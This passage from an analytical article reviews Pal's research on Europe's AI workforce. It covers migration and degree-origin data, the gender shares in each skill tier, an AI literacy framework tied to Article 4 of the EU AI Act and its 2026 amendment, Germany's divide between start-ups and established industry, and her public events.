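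The warning seems justified for the German figure. The brief counts just over 17,000 Tier 2 workers in Germany and about 117,000 AI workers in all. If Tier 2 grew by 65%, it had a little over 10,000 people in 2024. Pal and her colleagues put that tier at 18% of Germany's AI workforce at the time, which implies a total of about 57,000. Germany's AI workforce would then have doubled in 17 months, while the worldwide count stayed at about 1.6 million. It seems more likely that Revelio Labs now covers Germany better than in 2024, when it had profiles for only a quarter of the labour force.

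BCG's 2025 data on skilled workers in all fields are also evidence against a German boom, with inflows down 9% and outflows up 3%. Germany could still be gaining people overall, and AI specialists may not follow the general pattern. The two sources agree more closely on the broader shift towards Europe. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) reported that international moves by people with PhDs had fallen by 19% and that English-speaking countries were losing ground to continental Europe.

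Pal told Science|Business that Paris had been Europe's AI hub in 2024 and that Germany and the Netherlands were now emerging as "magnets of talent". France's decline is less of a reversal than this suggests, because in Hemmen and Pal's data for early 2024 it was already the only one of six countries losing more AI workers than it gained. French visas for salaried workers also fell 15.9% in 2025, which is further evidence of a slowdown. But the brief describes France as the largest net European destination for American tech workers, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of nearly half its AI researchers and engineers.

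The brief also tracks where AI workers took their degrees:

| Workforce | Country of degree | April 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | India | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| Ireland | India | 21.9% | 29.8% |
| United Arab Emirates | India | 28.2% | 33.4% |
| United States | India | 15.6% | 19.0% |
| United States | China | 10.6% | 7.7% |
| France | China | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Singapore | China | 15.3% | 10.8% |

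The Indian-trained share rose in most major destinations, confirming Europe's dependence on India. The size of the Irish jump is uncertain, because Hemmen and Pal had already reported 28% in 2024 using LinkedIn's data. The Chinese-trained share fell in every major destination. The brief links this to Beijing's efforts to bring scientists home, but Revelio Labs has little data on China, so engineers who return there are no longer counted.

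Domestic training appears to be growing as well. The share of AI workers with a degree from the country they work in rose from 46% to 49.8% in Germany and from 50.2% to 59.1% in Finland. The brief links such gains to investment in education, but Finland's nine-point rise in 17 months is very fast for a policy that takes years to produce graduates. The German figure also conflicts with Pal and Schneider's later paper, in which fewer than four in ten AI workers had foreign degrees even in Berlin. The half without a German degree in the April brief may include people whose university is unknown.

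Pal told Science|Business that Europe's reputation in India was rising compared with America's. She said that "as an Indian" she had always heard that the US offered better salaries and more opportunities, but she was now "seeing a shift in perspective". She added that a change in sentiment could change where people go even without "hard policy". This shift is not yet visible in the table, where the Indian-trained share grew by 3.4 percentage points in the US and by only 0.6 in the EU. The data also end too early to test her and Quattrucci's prediction, because they stop in September 2025, the month of the H-1B announcement.

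Women make up 36.7% of Tier 0, 24.9% of Tier 1 and 20.9% of Tier 2 in the EU countries studied. This fits the earlier finding that few women work in AI, and their share is lowest in the most technical jobs. In Tier 2 it fell from 21.4% to 19.3% in Germany, rose from 23.8% to 24.6% in France and held steady at 24.6% in the Netherlands. Interface suggests that the French rise may only mean that fewer foreign specialists, who are more often men, are working there. The changes could also be due to chance. If the 2024 figures come from the same samples of 1,000 people per country as *Technical Tiers*, the German figure is based on about 180 people and could be off by six points in either direction.

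## AI literacy, company skills and the future of jobs in 2026

Pal's earlier studies mostly counted specialists. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, which interface published on 25 August 2026, covers a much larger group, the employees who use AI at work without building it. Lucia Velasco was the first author, with Pal and Schneider as co-authors. The paper was meant to help employers work out how much training Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires, since neither the Act nor the European Commission had specified this.

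### Three levels of AI literacy

Velasco, Pal and Schneider keep the Act's definition of AI literacy and take the course content mainly from DigComp 3.0, the EU's catalogue of 21 digital competences, and AILit, a framework for schools that the Commission wrote with the OECD. They add their own rule for how much of this each worker needs. An operator who oversees a credit-scoring model needs more than an accountant who uses a chatbot, because the operator's mistakes could deny someone a loan.

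The rule has three levels, and each includes the ones below it:

| Level | Who | What they should know | What the employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | All staff, contractors and service providers | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, and common risks such as made-up answers, bias and data leaks | A record of awareness training or something similar |
| L1 | People whose job requires them to use AI | The limits of their own tools, how to write prompts and check the results, their legal duties, and when to report a problem | Training records for each system and a written reason for the choice of training |
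| L2 | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to monitor the system, spot faults and bias, and decide when to override it | A documented test of competence and a record of who oversees what, reviewed at least once a year |

"High-risk" is the Act's term for systems that can seriously affect people, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring.

The levels resemble Pal's three tiers of AI skill, but the tiers rank people by technical depth, while the levels depend on how much someone uses AI and what could go wrong. A personnel manager who has never written code but screens job applicants with AI would be in Tier 0 and at L2. A deep learning engineer is in Tier 2 but may need only L1 training if none of her systems is high-risk.

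An employer applies the framework in five steps. It lists its AI systems and the people who deal with them, assigns each person a level, trains them to that level, records what it did and why, and reviews all this when systems or jobs change. These steps appear only in interface's PDF. The web version mentions five steps but lists uses of the framework instead.

The brief has no complete example, but a recruiter's job shows how the steps would work. Suppose her company uses software to rank applicants, and she uses a chatbot to draft job adverts. The company lists both tools. A colleague who only drafts adverts needs L1 training, which covers checking the chatbot's drafts. The recruiter needs L2 training because ranking applicants is a high-risk use. As well as checking drafts, she learns to notice if the software keeps putting women near the bottom and to know when to overrule it. The company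 then tests whether she can do this, records that she oversees the software, and checks again after a year, or sooner if the supplier changes the product.

This is simple enough for a small company to use, but Velasco, Pal and Schneider write that no published evidence shows any AI literacy programme achieving what Article 4 calls for. Companies mostly teach people to be productive with AI, while the law is about recognising its failures. Existing tests of AI literacy were designed for students or the general public, and nobody has checked whether they work across cultures.

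For this reason, the three advise against introducing certificates until there is a reliable test. Their own framework also has this problem. The records at L0 and L1 can show that someone took a course but not that they understood it, and L2 requires a competence test, but no validated one exists for workplaces. The three also hope that workers will carry recognised AI skills from one employer to the next, which will be difficult without a certificate or some other proof.

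### How Article 4 changed

Under the original Article 4, organisations had to ensure a "sufficient" level of AI literacy, but only "to their best extent". This duty covered staff, contractors and others who operated AI systems on the organisation's behalf. The Act did not define "sufficient", and the Commission's guidance did not prescribe a course, test or certificate.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed lifting the duty from companies. *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a comparison of the old and new wording by the law firm William Fry, shows that the Commission and member states would only have had to "encourage" companies to act. According to Niestadt's European Parliament briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission expected this to save businesses about €223 million. That was more than half of the annual savings it hoped for from all its changes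 to the Act. Telecoms companies supported the idea, while the EU's data protection authorities, the consumer organisation BEUC and a European doctors' association objected.

Parliament and the national governments chose something in between. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, companies still have to support AI literacy, but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, which requires employers to make an effort but not to reach a particular result. The old duty also required only best efforts, so the practical difference may be fairly small. The main change is the loss of the word "sufficient", which had at least given regulators a standard to interpret.

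The framework set out to explain the word "sufficient", and the PDF still presents the levels as a way to work out what it means. The PDF also calls the amendment provisional, a month after it took effect. The web version has the same date but describes the new law correctly and presents the levels as a way to choose proportionate measures. Using them this way still makes sense, because employers must consider what their staff already know, how they will use a system and whom it will affect. But an employer could probably now comply by doing much less than the framework recommends.

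L2 should have the firmest legal basis, since the Act has separate rules on training and human oversight for high-risk systems. These rules had not started to apply, contrary to the PDF's statement that they "remain in force". Niestadt gives their original date as 2 August 2026, and A&O Shearman notes that the July amendment postponed the high-risk obligations. Our recruiter's employer would therefore be preparing for a future duty, but it would have good reasons to train her anyway, because unfair rejections can harm applicants and lead to claims against the company.

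The amendment may also help the framework. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives. The European Parliament and Council suggest DigComp and AILit as starting points, the same two sources that Velasco, Pal and Schneider use. The three also want a European benchmark for the content of each level, and the Board's recommendations could become one.

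They found no other jurisdiction with a binding duty of this kind across the whole economy. Britain aims to train 10 million workers by 2030 through partnerships with technology companies. The United States promotes AI education without requiring employers to take part, and China has concentrated on schools.

### Start-ups and established industry in Germany

On 2 September 2026, eight days after the literacy brief, interface published *Germany's AI Divide*, in which Pal and Schneider returned to specialists and looked more closely at the companies that employ them. They combined Revelio Labs data from September 2025 with a list of German AI companies, mostly start-ups, from the data platform Dealroom. They also interviewed people in universities, industry and government.

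Among the industrial sectors, automotive services employs the most AI professionals, about 6,500. The car industry's share of AI employment is highest in Baden-Württemberg, at 13%, followed by Lower Saxony, where Volkswagen has its headquarters, at 12%. Berlin is strong in start-ups, with 808 of the listed companies, or about one for every 20 AI professionals, while Baden-Württemberg has 185, or about one for every 130.

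Pal and Schneider conclude that start-ups bring in more people from abroad, while the industrial states rely mostly on German graduates. Established companies can also retrain their existing staff. Volkswagen's internal AI training has reached 130,000 employees, more than the total number of AI professionals in Germany, although that figure does not measure what they learned.

The evidence about hiring is indirect because the study compares places rather than employers. Berlin has many start-ups and the highest share of foreign-educated AI workers, but the data do not show whether those workers are at the start-ups. Munich, second at 33%, has many of Bavaria's largest companies as well as start-ups. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern also ranks high, which Pal and Schneider attribute to a few universities that recruit internationally. Language may explain part of the pattern, since an office that works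 in English can hire from almost anywhere. Pal and Schneider think language requirements may keep foreign specialists out of industrial jobs.

They want public training programmes to concentrate on small suppliers, which cannot run programmes like Volkswagen's, and industrial firms to keep more of their experienced specialists. Unpublished interface data show that the number of AI professionals at director level fell by about 6% between 2024 and 2025. They also suggest ways to keep foreign recruits, including English-speaking public offices, language support that employers help pay for, and more housing in the main AI cities.

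For healthcare they propose funding for doctorates that combine medicine with machine learning, routes for clinicians into data jobs, and money for hospitals to hire. These would help if hospitals lack AI staff, but the count of 3,500 may exaggerate the shortage. It covers people whose employers are in the healthcare and wellness sector, so an engineer who writes hospital software at an IT company would probably appear under IT services.

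### Are ordinary users the bigger shortage?

In an interview after October 2025, Pal said she was more concerned about the lack of Tier 0 workers than the lack of Tier 2 specialists. She said only 13.5% of EU companies used AI, yet a lot of the money went into infrastructure meant to attract top talent. She thought too little attention went to the people who make AI useful in ordinary companies.

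The 13.5% figure, which she took from the Commission's Apply AI Strategy, was for 2024. According to the Eurostat numbers in interface's literacy brief, 20% of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, almost half more than the year before. The share was 55% among large companies. National figures ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

Four in five companies still did not use AI in 2025, so the newer data do not disprove her argument. But they make it less likely that a shortage of AI-literate staff is the main obstacle, because such staff can hardly have become so much more common in a year. Some companies may have no good use for AI yet, or may worry about cost or the law. Adoption figures also don't show how widely each company uses AI, since a company counts as a user whether one team uses it or everyone does.

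Her own research does not rank Tier 0 first either. In the July 2025 study, the mismatch between job adverts and workers was slightly larger in Tier 2. Her view that Tier 0 matters more seems to be a judgement about where Europe spends too little. The literacy brief contains a better argument for it. Nearly a quarter of European workers already use AI for their jobs, according to a Commission survey that interface cites, and many may not know how it fails, a problem that rapid adoption makes more urgent.

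### Moving up a tier when jobs are changing

Pal advised companies to work out which kind of AI worker they need before hiring. She described AI skills as "stackable", meaning that people can build on the skills they have and move up one tier at a time. A company that needs deep learning engineers could train its software developers, and one that needs developers could train AI-literate staff from other departments.

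The first of these moves fits her research well, since she believes Europe has more Tier 1 workers than jobs for them. The second is harder to justify, because a project manager who spent years learning to program would join the one group that, on her account, already has too many people. It could still make sense within a company that has a particular job to fill, but it is risky as general advice.

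According to interface's summary of the Politico article that quotes Pal, autonomous AI tools are beginning to replace skills once thought safe, such as coding. If these tools take over much of a junior developer's work, Tier 1 may offer fewer entry-level jobs and fewer chances to gain the experience needed for Tier 2. In the interview, Pal asked whether Europe should still train people as data scientists and software engineers or whether those roles would evolve, and she said the skill layers might change. Her tiers are therefore more useful for describing today's workforce than for planning a career over the next ten years.

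She also noted that many companies were moving from hiring by qualification to hiring by skill, which fits her earlier objection to EU plans that rely on formal qualifications. Hiring by skill works best where an employer can test the skill directly, such as by asking a programmer to fix code. AI literacy is harder to check, and validated tests for it are lacking, so employers may fall back on degrees and course certificates.

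Pal gave a similar explanation for why graduates were struggling to find work. She cited a report, without naming it, that found the number of graduate jobs was steady but graduates' degrees did not match them. She said many courses had added AI to their titles without changing what they taught. That may be true, but outdated courses are an old problem. They would explain a recent rise in graduate unemployment only if employers' needs had changed quickly, perhaps partly because of AI.

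Pal advised individuals to keep learning and stay flexible, because it is hard to predict which skills will matter in five years. She told Politico that there was "no clarity around what job roles will look like in the future" and called this an "ambiguous time". The Politico article, *The AI doom list is long. The political answers are still short*, also covered industry executives' fears about autonomous agents and job losses. According to interface's undated summary of the article, Brussels had no major policy initiative on AI's effect on jobs and was leaving labour policy to national governments, while EU policymakers concentrated on competitiveness and possible deregulation.

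### Public events in 2026

Pal took part in two public events in the first half of 2026. On 2 February she was named for a panel discussion, an official pre-event for the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting. The listing on interface's AI programme page does not include the panel's topic or her remarks.

The Brussels AGI Collective, a group that discusses what advanced AI means for Europe, invited Pal to give a talk in Brussels on 2 April about her July 2025 study, *Solving Europe's AI talent equation*. David Timis moderated the conversation that followed. The advertised topics were the evidence on AI skills, the gaps in Europe's workforce and what a credible talent strategy might look like. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people to work on AI safety, supported the event.
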